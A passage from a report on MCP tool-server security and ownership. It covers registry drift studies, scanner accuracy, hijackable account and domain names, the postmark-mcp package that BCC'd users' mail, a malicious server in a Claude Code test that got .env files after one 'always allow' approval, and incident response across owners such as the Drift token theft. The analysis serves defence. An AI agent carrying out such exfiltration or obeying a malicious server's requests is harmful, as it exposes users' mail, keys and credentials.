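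The census can't show how often tools changed, because the registry does not version tool definitions and none of the 72,606 records includes them. If the refund server were public, the switch from an amount to a percentage would not appear in its registry history. Reading the source code may not reveal such a change either, because a remote server can run code that differs entirely from its public repository, as OX Security's research lead points out in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The 51.1% is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, since it includes harmless edits and omits changes to tools.

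### Why two studies of the same registry seem to disagree

Half of the servers in Kraishan's comparison changed, but Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that the registry records of most servers stayed the same over 88.6 days. He used 120 saved copies of the official registry, made between April 30 and July 28, 2026, and calculated a hash of each server's record, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes. Of the 18,748 servers that he could observe often enough, 14,096 (75.2%) kept the same hash throughout.

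Most of the disagreement comes from the denominators. Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out the 12,743 servers with only one version, because they have no earlier version to compare against. If they are included, the same 4,547 changed servers make up 21% of the registry.

| Study | Servers that changed | Compared with | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 4,547 | Servers with several versions (8,900) | 51.1% | Up to 11 months |
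| Kraishan, recalculated | 4,547 | All servers in the registry (21,643) | 21.0% | Up to 11 months |
| Bharti | 4,652 | Servers observed often enough (18,748) | 24.8% | Up to 88.6 days |

The figures in the last two rows are close partly by coincidence. Bharti counted a change to any part of a record, while Kraishan counted changes to only three parts but over a longer period. The registry also grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers during Bharti's study, so most had been listed for only part of it.

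The share of servers that change over a fixed period is more useful to a team that has just approved one. Bharti found that 11.9% of the servers listed on a given day had a changed record within 30 days, and three separate 30-day periods gave similar results (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). Only 3.3% had a new description.

New servers change most often. Bharti followed 5,594 servers from their first week in the registry to their tenth, and their rate of change fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 server-days (one server listed for one day is one server-day). Kraishan found that servers that changed typically did so first on the day they were published. He concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. That doesn't follow for most users, because someone who installs a server a month after its publisher corrected it will review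 the corrected version.

### Why compounding a daily rate overstates drift

On a typical day in Bharti's study, 1.465% of records changed. It is tempting to use this rate to estimate how many servers will have changed after a month. If 98.535% stay the same each day, the share that has changed after 30 days should be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 35.8%.

The measured share was 11.9%, a third of the formula's figure. By day 89, the formula gives 73.1%, but the measured share was 19.1%. Bharti has less data for this longer period and treats the measured figure as a weak trend.

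The formula goes wrong because it assumes that each day's changes are spread evenly over all the servers, including those that have never changed. Suppose one server in a registry of 100 changes every day and the other 99 never do. The daily rate is 1%, so compounding predicts that 26% will have changed after 30 days, but only 1% will have. Changes in the real registry are also concentrated, though less extremely. The 15,805 changes that Bharti recorded came from just 4,652 servers, and the busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes.

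Multiplying probabilities across servers is safer than multiplying them across days, provided the servers change independently. If the retailer had picked its three outside servers (ticketing, mail and the converter) at random from the registry, the chance of at least one of their records changing within 30 days would be 1 − 0.881^3, or about 32%. Established servers from large vendors probably change less often, and servers from the same publisher might change together.

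Past changes help predict later ones. Among servers present for the whole study, 31.2% of those that changed in the first half changed again in the second, compared with 4.4% of the others. But watching only the servers with the most past changes would miss most new changes. When Bharti ranked servers by their past changes, the top 5% included only 26–29% of the existing servers that changed next. Around half of the servers that changed were new and had no history to rank.

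### Do unstable servers have more security flaws?

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. Servers that had changed silently had 2.96 times higher odds of a high-severity finding than other servers (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). This ratio compares odds rather than percentages, so if 10% of the other servers had such a finding, about 25% of the silently changed ones would.

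Many of the scanner's findings were wrong. Kraishan checked 294 of them by hand, 42 for each of seven kinds of weakness, and found that 56% were correct. (The scanner found no examples of the eighth kind, instructions hidden in a tool's description.) Its precision varied widely:

| Weakness | Findings that were correct | Servers flagged | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 93% | 2.96% | 2.75% |
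| Passing a caller's credential to another service | 79% | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Network access without authentication | 71% | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Fetching addresses without checking them | 71% | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 38% | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Excessive access | 24% | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Running commands from untrusted input | 17% | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The 56% gives rare and common weaknesses equal weight. Weighting them by the number of servers flagged would raise the share of correct findings to about 68%. The scanner flagged 11.1% of servers for a severe weakness, which Kraishan's correction reduces to roughly 7.6%. He also inspected 120 files that the scanner had passed and found problems in two. One person did all the labelling, so we don't know whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

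Size may explain part of the link between drift and flaws, since the 2.96 isn't adjusted for it. A server with more code gives the scanner more chances to find a match, and larger projects may also revise their registry entries more often. In a separate analysis, Kraishan found that the odds of a severe finding nearly doubled with each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the number of files. He suggests that drift and flaws may both come from immature development practices, and doesn't claim that one causes the other. Frequent silent changes could still be a useful warning sign, because anyone can see them without access to the code.

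Servers with a code change in the previous 180 days were no less likely to have a severe finding than the rest (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.68). Maintenance may still help, because the confidence interval includes a modest benefit and half of the repositories had changed within 16 days of the census, which left few neglected ones for comparison.

GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, had almost no correlation with the number of findings. In the analysis that adjusted for size and age, more stars went with lower odds of a severe finding, and a server with 1,000 stars had an estimated one-fifth the odds of an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers usually have more code, which raises the odds, and the median server has only one star. Severe findings affected 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second least popular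 tenth, with no steady trend in between. Stars, size, age, maintenance and licensing together explained little of the difference between servers.

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* reaches a similar conclusion about 9,695 servers. The average number of security issues hardly varied with stars or development activity, and servers with a directory's verification badge had almost as many as those without one. This support is weaker than it appears because the issues came from Oliveira and Fiser's AI-run audit, which raised so many false alarms that they could easily hide a real difference between good and bad servers.

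### Names that someone else can claim

A catalogue entry can outlast the account or domain that it points to. Whoever registers the name next may then inherit the server's users.

In mid-2025, Li and Gao checked four server directories that link to code hosted elsewhere, almost always on GitHub, and found 1,379 dead links. For 212 of these, the GitHub account no longer existed. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days, so a stranger could register it, recreate the missing repository and appear in the directory as the original author.

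Another 304 vulnerable links still worked because GitHub redirected them after the repository owners renamed their accounts. If a stranger registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the link leads to the stranger's code. In 139 cases, the same server was also listed under the new account, so a user could choose the vulnerable entry by mistake.

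Li and Gao did not register any of the accounts or report that anyone else had. Their figures may be too high, because they checked only whether each account existed, not whether the 90 days had passed. Some servers also appeared in more than one directory. The retailer runs its own copy of the database server, so that server would be safe from this attack unless somebody fetched an update from the original project.

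Owners can also lose control without giving up their accounts. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens that developers had accidentally included in 5,659 public configuration examples, five of which still worked. Anyone who copied a working token could have changed the server's code while the real owner was still listed and active. When the researchers repeated the search after reporting the problem, they found only one token, which had expired.

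A takeover should be harder in the official registry, where a stranger would need control of the GitHub account or domain behind a name. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a name disappeared from the registry and later returned. In 735 of them, the record came back unchanged, so most of the disappearances were probably brief technical faults. In the other 43, the contents had changed, but Bharti had no ownership data and can't say whether any of the names had changed hands. Someone who re-registered a deleted GitHub account might gain control of its registry names, but neither study tested this.

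Domains can also expire. Of the roughly 117 dead hostnames in OX Security's September 2026 survey, six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured with the old address and could respond with any tools they chose. Six is a very small share of the total, and OX Security doesn't report how many agents were still calling those addresses. But the attack would be cheap, and the host would have little reason to suspect anything because the address had already been approved.

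### The email server that copied its users' mail

A publisher can also turn a server malicious without any change of ownership. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark email service, was secretly copying its users' emails to an outside address.

According to Koi, the publisher took the code from Postmark's GitHub repository and released it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the outside address in the BCC field of every message. Koi describes this as the only change, so an agent would have seen the same tool and received the same confirmation that its email had been sent. Kraishan's method would probably also have missed the change, because the package's name and description didn't need to change.

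Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident. A stranger was responsible for the code that handled customers' messages, but users may have assumed that it came from Postmark, the company responsible for the email service.

Koi's estimate of the damage is much less certain than its account of the code. It assumed that 20% of about 1,500 weekly downloads represented active organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) put the package's total downloads at only 1,643, and a package can be downloaded without being used. Koi calls the figures a guess, and it sells a product for detecting this kind of attack.

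ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. The fifteen clean versions looked like a track record, but the publisher had produced them in about two days. Koi's warning that a server can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious may be true in general, but it doesn't fit this case well. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16. The entry dates from September 26, nine days after that version appeared.

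When Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That prevented new downloads, but copies already on users' machines would have kept forwarding email until someone removed them. A company that had pinned the package to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the malicious line, though it would still have been running code from someone it didn't know.

### Approvals that stay in force

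Hosts often let users approve a tool permanently so they don't have to confirm every call. OX Security tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the older model Haiku 3.5. Muncaster reports that a malicious server first requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and received them without another approval prompt.

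According to OX Security, Anthropic replied that "always allow" is documented to work this way. Anthropic added that the model may recognise malicious content but that users shouldn't rely on it as a security boundary. The reply is a reasonable description of the product, since permanent approval means the user isn't asked again. But the user had seen only one harmless request when deciding. A newer model might have refused to read the second file, but the approval would still have covered it.

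The same thing could happen at the retailer without an attacker. An employee who checks the £38 refund for the kettle and clicks "always allow" also approves every later refund, including one for £900 next week and any made after the finance engineers change what the tool's input means.

Asking for confirmation every time can make people less careful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but an employee who has approved fifty ordinary refunds is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

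### Permission drift is less well measured

Researchers know much less about how permissions change in agent deployments than about how servers change. Both drift studies relied on a registry's public history, and no comparable public record exists for OAuth scopes or cloud permissions. No published study appears to have tracked how access grew across a set of agent deployments or how much of it went unused.

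Measuring permission drift requires three lists: the access someone approved, the access the credential has now, and the access the agent uses. Suppose the retailer's IT department approved three scopes for the mail token, allowing the agent to read, send and label messages. A year later, an employee has accepted the vendor's request to add calendars and contacts, but the agent only reads and sends messages. The token now has two more scopes than the IT department approved and three more than the agent needs. Comparing the token only with the original approval would miss the unused permission to label messages.

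The nearest figures come from Kraishan's scan. After correction, about 0.21% of servers had code that gave them excessive access, and 0.54% passed a caller's credential on to another service. Before correction, at least one of these problems appeared in 2.09% of remote servers and 1.25% of local ones. These low figures offer only limited reassurance, because the scan covered the code at one moment and not the credentials that companies give it, and a carefully written server can still be running with an administrator's password.

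Bharti's data indirectly suggest that access grows. Among the 861 servers that stated their number of tools in their registry description, he recorded 248 increases and 17 decreases, for a net gain of 2,435 tools. Most changes were small, but one server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. Publishers reported these counts themselves, and a new tool doesn't always bring new access, but it can when the approval covers the whole server. Li and Gao describe a host setting that runs every tool on every connected server without asking, which would include tools that didn't exist when the user turned it on.

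Divided ownership may be one reason for the lack of data. At the retailer, the IT department knows which scopes it approved for the mail token, but the mail vendor has the records of how the agent uses them. The support department approved the ticketing server, and the data team manages the warehouse server's credential. To measure the whole deployment, someone would have to collect records from all four. Even then, the database server would be missing, because the engineer who approved its access left no record of what it was supposed to reach.

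## What happens when an incident crosses several owners?

The person who notices a problem with an agent often can't fix it. At the fictional retailer, a support employee might spot a wrong refund, but the fault could be in any of six servers, in the host, or in how the model interpreted the servers' results. Each step of the response may depend on another owner.

| Step | What the responder may need from another owner |
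|---|---|
| Detect the problem | A report about something that looks normal in the responder's own logs |
| Find the responsible team | A working contact, and enough detail for that team to accept the case |
| Contain the damage | Someone able and allowed to switch off a server or the agent |
| Revoke credentials | Action by whoever issued or created each one |
| Notify those affected | A list of victims, which another company's logs may hold |
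| Repair the fault | A new release from whoever owns the code |

The steps don't always come in this order. Responders often contain an incident before they know its cause, and they may return to an earlier step when they learn something new.

### Finding the right team

Most of the published evidence on the second step comes from Microsoft, where a central system assigns each incident to one of thousands of teams. A team that receives another team's incident passes it on, and each reassignment is called a transfer hop.

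*DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) explains why incidents are often misrouted. When a customer reports that a virtual machine isn't responding, the fault may be in the machine, the network, the storage or a firewall, all of which can belong to different teams. Nearly a third of customer-reported incidents went to the wrong team first, and many of those made more than two hops between teams.

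Pham and colleagues also cite research on a large commercial cloud in which the harm from rerouted incidents took more than ten times as long to stop. That figure probably overstates the delay caused by choosing the wrong team first, because confusing incidents are more likely to be misrouted and would take longer even if they went straight to the right team. The share of incidents that needed rerouting in that research ranged from 4% to 92%, so an average would be a poor guide to any one service.

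Since October 2017, Microsoft has used DeepTriage, a machine-learning system that recommends which team should handle an incident. It scored 82.9% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Its training data consisted of past incidents, each labelled with the first team that mitigated it. The retailer couldn't build a similar system for its vendors because it has no record of which vendor teams resolved which incidents.

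More recent figures look better. In the generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, 9.3% of those detected by monitors needed reassignment, compared with 14.3% of those reported by people. Monitors have an advantage because they can put the name of the failing service in the ticket's title, but the gap is only about five percentage points. People reported 38.3% of the incidents, so about 11% of all incidents were reassigned at least once.

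The generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for other services. (Microsoft doesn't disclose how long a unit is.) Chen and colleagues attribute some of the difference to reassignment. However, the AI incidents took longer at every severity level and with every type of fix, so reassignment is unlikely to be the main reason.

Several teams can also work on the same failure without knowing it. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (Ghosh, Grover and colleagues, 2024) covers incidents from 2022 across 610 Microsoft services, including those behind Outlook and Teams. In one example, a bug affected calendar information in one product and then made staff directories less available in another. The two alerts had no obvious connection, and engineers had to link such incidents by hand. Linked incidents typically took longer to mitigate,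 which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to the manual work and to engineers investigating separately. Another reason may be that failures that spread are harder to stop, however well the teams communicate.

The first description of an incident may omit the service at fault. *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (Goel, Husain et al., 2024) gives the example of a drop in availability of the Teams login service. The initial summary included no error codes and named no outside service, but the cause was a network outage in Microsoft Azure. In such cases, engineers look up the services theirs depends on and contact the owners.

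The retailer shares some of these difficulties. Its servers depend on one another's results, and a person, not a monitor, will probably report a wrong refund. It has only six servers to consider, so guessing which one is at fault should be easier than at Microsoft. But Microsoft's teams share an employer, a ticket system and an on-call roster. The retailer must open a support request to pass an incident to its ticketing vendor, and the vendor can reply that its service is working normally. Passing an incident between companies is therefore likely to take longer than passing it within one, though none of these studies measured that.

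When a commercial tool server fails, a customer may have little information about the cause. On July 24, 2026, connections to the MCP service of Salesforce's Marketing Cloud began to fail at 13:20 UTC because Salesforce, while retiring a related service, had removed network access that the MCP service shared. Salesforce posted its first public notice at 17:47 and restored the service at 19:28, according to the status records that also contain its *Security Advisory* (2025). For more than four hours, a customer's agent team could see the failures but had no public notice that the fault was Salesforce's.

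### The stolen Drift tokens

Theft adds another difficulty because the victim's logs may show only permitted requests. The best-documented case involving an AI product and many owners is the theft of OAuth tokens from Drift in August 2025. Drift is an AI chat agent for business websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce, and Drift stored a token for each connection.

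The notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* trace the attack to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attacker was using by March 2025. The attacker later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's account of the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the attacker then exported customers' data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems.

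| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 8–18 | The attacker exports data from many companies' Salesforce accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare that it is a victim |
| August 26 | Google publishes its account |
| August 28 | Google reports that the attacker also reached email; Salesforce disables Drift, then every Salesloft connection |
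| September 2 | Cloudflare tells its own customers |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 7 | Salesforce restores the Salesloft connections, except Drift |

Salesforce says its own security teams detected the unusual activity, while Salesloft's first notice, on August 20, began with "Today, we detected a security issue in the Drift application". Both accounts may be true, since Salesforce could have noticed the strange exports before Salesloft found the problem in Drift. Salesforce was well placed to notice them because it could see the same app behaving oddly in many customers' accounts, while each customer could see only its own.

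Who could cancel a credential depended on its type. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Salesforce tokens centrally, and Google cancelled the tokens that gave Drift access to Google email accounts. But some customers had connected Drift to other products with API keys, which work like long-lived passwords. Only the customers could cancel those keys, and they had to do it in each product. A business that used both tokens and API keys could easily have thought that Salesloft had cancelled them all.

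Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. As Krebs on Security (2025) points out, it didn't mention that anyone had already stolen tokens. Administrators who reconnected Drift gave it new tokens. But Mandiant, the security company that investigated for Salesloft, later dated the intrusion from March 22 to September 5. Salesloft reported no sign of continuing attacks in August, and the new tokens may have been safe. Still, customers had to decide whether to trust Drift again without being able to inspect it, and more than a week passed before Salesforce blocked the connection.

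The known scope of the incident grew as other owners checked their own systems. Salesloft at first said, and repeated in a later update, that the incident didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues added that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on August 9, before Salesloft published its first notice, to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

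Salesforce then cut off every Salesloft product, although investigators found no evidence of more than limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application. This was a sensible precaution during the investigation, but it interrupted data flow between Salesforce and Salesloft for about ten days, affecting customers who hadn't made the decision. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) records a similar step in June 2026, when the company disabled the connection of another outside app, Klue Battlecards.

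#### Telling the victims

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce had described them as a "small number" of its customers. Many of these organisations then had to warn their own customers.

Cloudflare (2025) gives an unusually full account of that chain. The attacker first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and exported the text of its support cases on August 17, in just over three minutes. When Salesloft revoked the tokens on August 20, Cloudflare didn't know that its own data was involved. It found out on August 23 and notified affected customers on September 2, 16 days after the export.

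Those customers had reason to want the news sooner, because some had pasted passwords or keys into their support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, with no sign that anyone had misused them. It couldn't replace credentials to other companies' systems, so each customer had to read its old messages and replace any it found.

A company could be affected without hearing from a vendor. Elastic, a search-software company, investigated even though it had received no notice that the theft had affected it. Its Salesforce account was untouched, but it found one email account exposed through Drift's email feature. The security company Sophos (2025) asked three suppliers that worked with Drift whether they had been affected. When it published its statement, two had said no and it was still waiting for the third.

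Victims also needed information from Salesloft to identify the attacker in their own logs. The stolen tokens were valid, so the attacker's requests looked like successful logins by Drift. Salesloft published the network addresses that Drift normally used and told partners to treat any login with a Drift token from another address as suspicious. Without that list, a customer would have had to recognise the attacker by its behaviour. At Cloudflare, the attacker had deleted the record of the export job, and investigators reconstructed the job from other logs.

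The original break-in happened inside one company, so divided ownership didn't cause it. Divided ownership did delay notice to victims and increase the number of organisations that had to cancel credentials. It also helped, because Salesforce and Google could stop the misuse on their own platforms while Salesloft was still investigating.

### An AI tool that Vercel hadn't bought

In April 2026, a victim had to alert the AI company Context, which had lost tokens. Context had offered a workspace in which agents could act in users' other applications. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company had stopped an intrusion into its cloud environment in March, shut the environment down, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate and informed one customer it had identified as affected.

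Context learned in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The intruder appears to have used one of them at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Shutting down Context's environment wouldn't by itself have cancelled the copied tokens, because Google accepts such a token until it expires or someone revokes it.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker moved from Context to an employee's Google account, then to the employee's Vercel account and internal systems. There, the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that can include passwords and keys. Customers had not marked these variables as sensitive, an option that prevents anyone from reading them back later. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more accounts when it searched its logs more broadly.

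Vercel wasn't a Context customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context therefore couldn't have used a list of its business customers to work out that it needed to call Vercel. Vercel says the incident originated with the breach at Context, while Context points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Both are right, since Context lost the token and a narrower permission would have made it less useful.

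To help other organisations, Vercel published the identifier of Context's Google app and asked administrators to search for it. Vercel thought the breach might affect hundreds of users across many organisations, but each administrator could check only their own organisation's accounts. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, almost six months after publishing the identifier.

### A wrong refund at the retailer

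An update to the document converter, not an attacker, causes the retailer's next incident. The retailer's returns form lists the items in an order and asks the customer to tick the ones that arrived damaged. The converter used to turn a ticked box into "[x]" and an empty one into "[ ]", but the new version leaves both out. When a customer who bought a desk for £180 and a lamp for £24 ticks only the lamp, the model receives the heading "Items that arrived damaged" followed by "Desk" and "Lamp", and refunds the full £204.

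| Time | What happens | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 15:00 | The volunteer releases the new converter | A normal release |
| Tuesday 02:00 | The host restarts and downloads it | Agent team: six servers connected |
| Tuesday 10:14 | The agent fetches the form | Ticketing vendor: one file sent to an authorised client |
| Tuesday 10:14 | The converter extracts the text | At most, one file converted without errors |
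| Tuesday 10:15 | The agent looks up the order and its delivery | Database server: one valid query; data team: two items delivered |
| Tuesday 10:15 | The agent issues the refund | Finance engineers: valid order, amount within its total |
| Tuesday 10:16 | The agent emails the customer | Mail vendor: one message sent with a valid token |

Every owner could honestly report that their part was working. The volunteer might even have considered the change an improvement, since someone reading or searching a document may not need the brackets.

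At 16:30 on Friday, an accountant notices a sharp rise in refunds and tells the finance engineers. They find that every refund was valid and pass the incident to the agent team. The agent team sees that the model received a list of damaged items containing both the desk and the lamp. It suspects that the ticketing vendor is sending corrupted forms and opens a support request. On Monday morning, the vendor replies that the stored form is intact. A developer then compares the form with the converted text, sees that the ticks are missing from the text, and reinstalls the old converter at 11:30.

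If the agent was overpaying customers by £600 a day, the retailer lost about £2,200 before anyone noticed and another £1,700 or so during the 67 hours it took to find the cause. The incident was handed over only twice, but the second handover was between companies and spanned a weekend.

The repair itself was quick because the converter is a local package and the agent team could go back to the previous version. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved 15.2% of serious generative AI incidents by undoing a change and 7.6% by fixing code. Only the vendor could have undone a change or fixed code on the remote ticketing server.

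#### Joining the logs

To investigate the refund, someone has to connect records that use different identifiers.

| Log | What identifies the customer's case |
|---|---|
| Ticketing | Ticket number and file name |
| Document converter | File name, if it keeps a log |
| Database and warehouse data | Order number |
| Refunds | Order number and payment number |
| Mail | Customer's address and message number |
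| Host | All of these, if the agent team saves the full calls and results |

The order number links the refund to the database and warehouse records, but not to the form. An investigator could try to match the logs by time, which would work when the agent has few customers but become guesswork when it is handling dozens at once. Only the host's log links all the records in the case. The trace labels in MCP's July revision would link them more reliably if every owner recorded the labels.

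Even perfectly joined logs would show only valid requests. To find this fault, the developer also needed the original form, the text the converter returned, and the converter's version number before and after Tuesday's restart. In the earlier case of the ambiguous refund percentage, the investigator would have needed the tool description the model received that day. The agent team has to save these things before an incident, because a remote server may no longer provide the old description and the ticketing vendor may delete old attachments. Saving them also creates a privacy risk, because the forms and conversations contain customers' personal data.

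The logs also need to record who made each request. The database server still uses the departed engineer's password, so the database team can't tell the agent's queries from those of anyone else who knows the password.

#### Who can stop the agent?

On Friday afternoon, the finance engineers could have stopped the losses by switching off their refund server, even without knowing the cause. But the server was working correctly, and switching it off would also have blocked legitimate refunds. The agent team could have taken the narrower step of removing the refund server from the host's configuration, which would have left the agent able to answer other questions. The payment company could have blocked the refund server's credential, but it had no reason to suspect a problem.

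The agent team's on-call engineer is the best choice to handle an incident that crosses several owners, because the host is the only place where one person can disconnect any server or shut down the agent. That engineer also needs permission to do so. The support department relies on the agent and might object to losing it on a Friday evening. The retailer's table of owners lists incident contacts for individual servers but not for the agent as a whole, so it identifies no one who could settle the dispute.

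Stopping the agent wouldn't have been enough if the new converter had been malicious. The converter runs with the host's permissions, so it could have copied any credentials that the host could read, and those would keep working after the host shut down. The IT department would have to cancel the mail token, the support department the ticketing credential, the data team the warehouse credential, and the finance engineers the refund credential. For the database server, the agent team would first have to find someone who knew which credentials it accepted.

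## Who do protocol rules, platform terms and laws hold responsible?

Besides the fictional retailer's own arrangements, outside rules assign duties for tool servers, and the consequences of ignoring them vary. A server that breaks the MCP specification may not work with other software. A developer who breaks a directory's terms may lose the listing, and a company that breaks the law may face a fine. Ignoring official guidance usually carries no penalty.

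### Who governs the protocol

Anthropic created MCP but no longer controls it alone. In December 2025, the company donated the standard to AAIF (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. AAIF's board controls the budget and admits new projects, while MCP's maintainers decide what the protocol contains.

Model Context Protocol's governance rules give final authority to two lead maintainers, who can veto any decision. Core maintainers steer the specification, and other maintainers are responsible for particular parts, such as one SDK. Seats belong to individuals, not their employers. The core maintainers are responsible for any part of the project that has no maintainer of its own, whereas the retailer's database server has no such default owner.

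Model Context Protocol's security policy covers only the project's own work. It directs reports of SDK flaws to the SDK concerned, but the project accepts no vulnerability reports for the reference servers that developers copy. Anyone who finds a flaw in another developer's server has to contact that developer.

### How the authorisation rules changed

MCP launched with no rules about who may call a server. Dhamsania (2026) lists the later changes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*.

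| Revision | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; developers chose their own method |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | A new way for clients to identify themselves, using a document at a web address |
| July 2026 | The older method, Dynamic Client Registration, is deprecated; clients must check who issued a login reply |

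The June 2025 change limits the damage one owner can do to another. Under the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, a server that uses MCP authorisation must reject any token issued for a different server and must not pass such tokens on. An attacker who took over the retailer's ticketing server could not use the tokens the agent sends there to get into the mail server.

The July 2026 check addresses an attack that, according to Model Context Protocol, is more common when one client deals with many servers. When someone logs in, an authorisation server replies with a code, which the client exchanges for a token. In the attack, a malicious authorisation server tries to make the client send it a code that an honest one issued. The client must now compare the issuer named in the reply with the one it recorded earlier. A reply that names no issuer still passes unless the authorisation server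 has announced that it includes one. The maintainers expect a later revision to make naming the issuer compulsory.

Dhamsania argues that servers built in MCP's first year probably rest on assumptions the specification has since dropped. This is plausible, but the article doesn't count such servers. The rules also still permit some older practices. Authorisation was optional when Model Context Protocol (2025) first published rules for it, and it still is. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months, so software can keep using the older registration method until at least July 2027.

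One current rule may add to permission drift. When a task needs more access, the client should request the new scopes together with all those it requested before. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as a way to help agents on long tasks keep access they still need. But if the retailer's agent once asked for calendar access for a single job, every later request for more access would include the calendar too.

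### Consent to tool calls

The overview of the Model Context Protocol's specification doesn't formally require hosts to get users' consent before invoking a tool. It says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but it also says that words such as "must" are formal requirements only when capitalised, and this one is in lower case. The only capitalised instruction in that passage is that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications. A host that lets an employee approve all future refunds with one click therefore doesn't break a formal requirement.

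The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce these principles. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a tool's description can explain how to call it but can't guarantee that a particular call is authorised or fits company policy. The paper concludes that MCP needs controls in the host. At the retailer, the agent team is responsible for those controls.

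### What the official registry removes

Publishers in the official registry prove that they control the account or domain behind a server's name, and they accept terms that forbid malware and false claims of affiliation. A package like postmark-mcp, which secretly copied its users' mail, would break the ban on malware and probably the ban on false claims of affiliation.

The MCP registry is more lenient with careless publishers than with malicious ones. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but not buggy servers or those with security vulnerabilities. They prefer an open registry and leave stricter moderation to others. One argument for this approach is that removing every vulnerable server would also remove popular ones whose owners were already working on a fix. But an abandoned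 server with a known flaw can stay listed for as long as it runs.

Removal also takes several steps to reach users. The registry marks the entry as "deleted" but normally keeps its details available. Marketplaces that copy the registry may then drop the server. Under the Model Context Protocol's design, these marketplaces should check for new data about once an hour, and hosts should read them instead of the registry itself. None of these steps switches off a copy that is already running.

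Model Context Protocol (2025) published the registry's terms of service while the registry was in preview. The terms disclaim responsibility for the listed servers and recommend that users evaluate each one before using it.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft check

Commercial directories do more checking. Anthropic reviews the verified servers, or "connectors", in its *Connectors directory* for security, reliability and compatibility, while community connectors only have to pass automated checks. Both kinds work the same way once a user connects them. Anthropic cautions on another version of the page that verification "isn't a security audit", so the retailer couldn't tell from the label whether anyone had looked for a flaw like the one in its document converter.

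Anthropic's two main documents for developers differ on what happens after a server is listed. In its directory policy, Anthropic describes both initial and ongoing reviews. In its terms, it says that it may test a server at any time but has no obligation to monitor it. The two documents are compatible, but customers who rely on the reviews should know that Anthropic hasn't promised to do them.

The terms are stricter with developers, who must have a way to receive vulnerability reports, investigate them with reasonable care, and cover Anthropic's losses if their software leads to a claim. The policy also requires them to maintain the software and address problems "within reasonable timeframes". These rules would help people who report flaws, as Padilla did, and find that many developers have no security contact. But "reasonable" doesn't set a specific deadline, and the developer owes these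 duties to Anthropic, so the retailer probably couldn't enforce the terms itself. It could complain to Anthropic, which could remove the listing.

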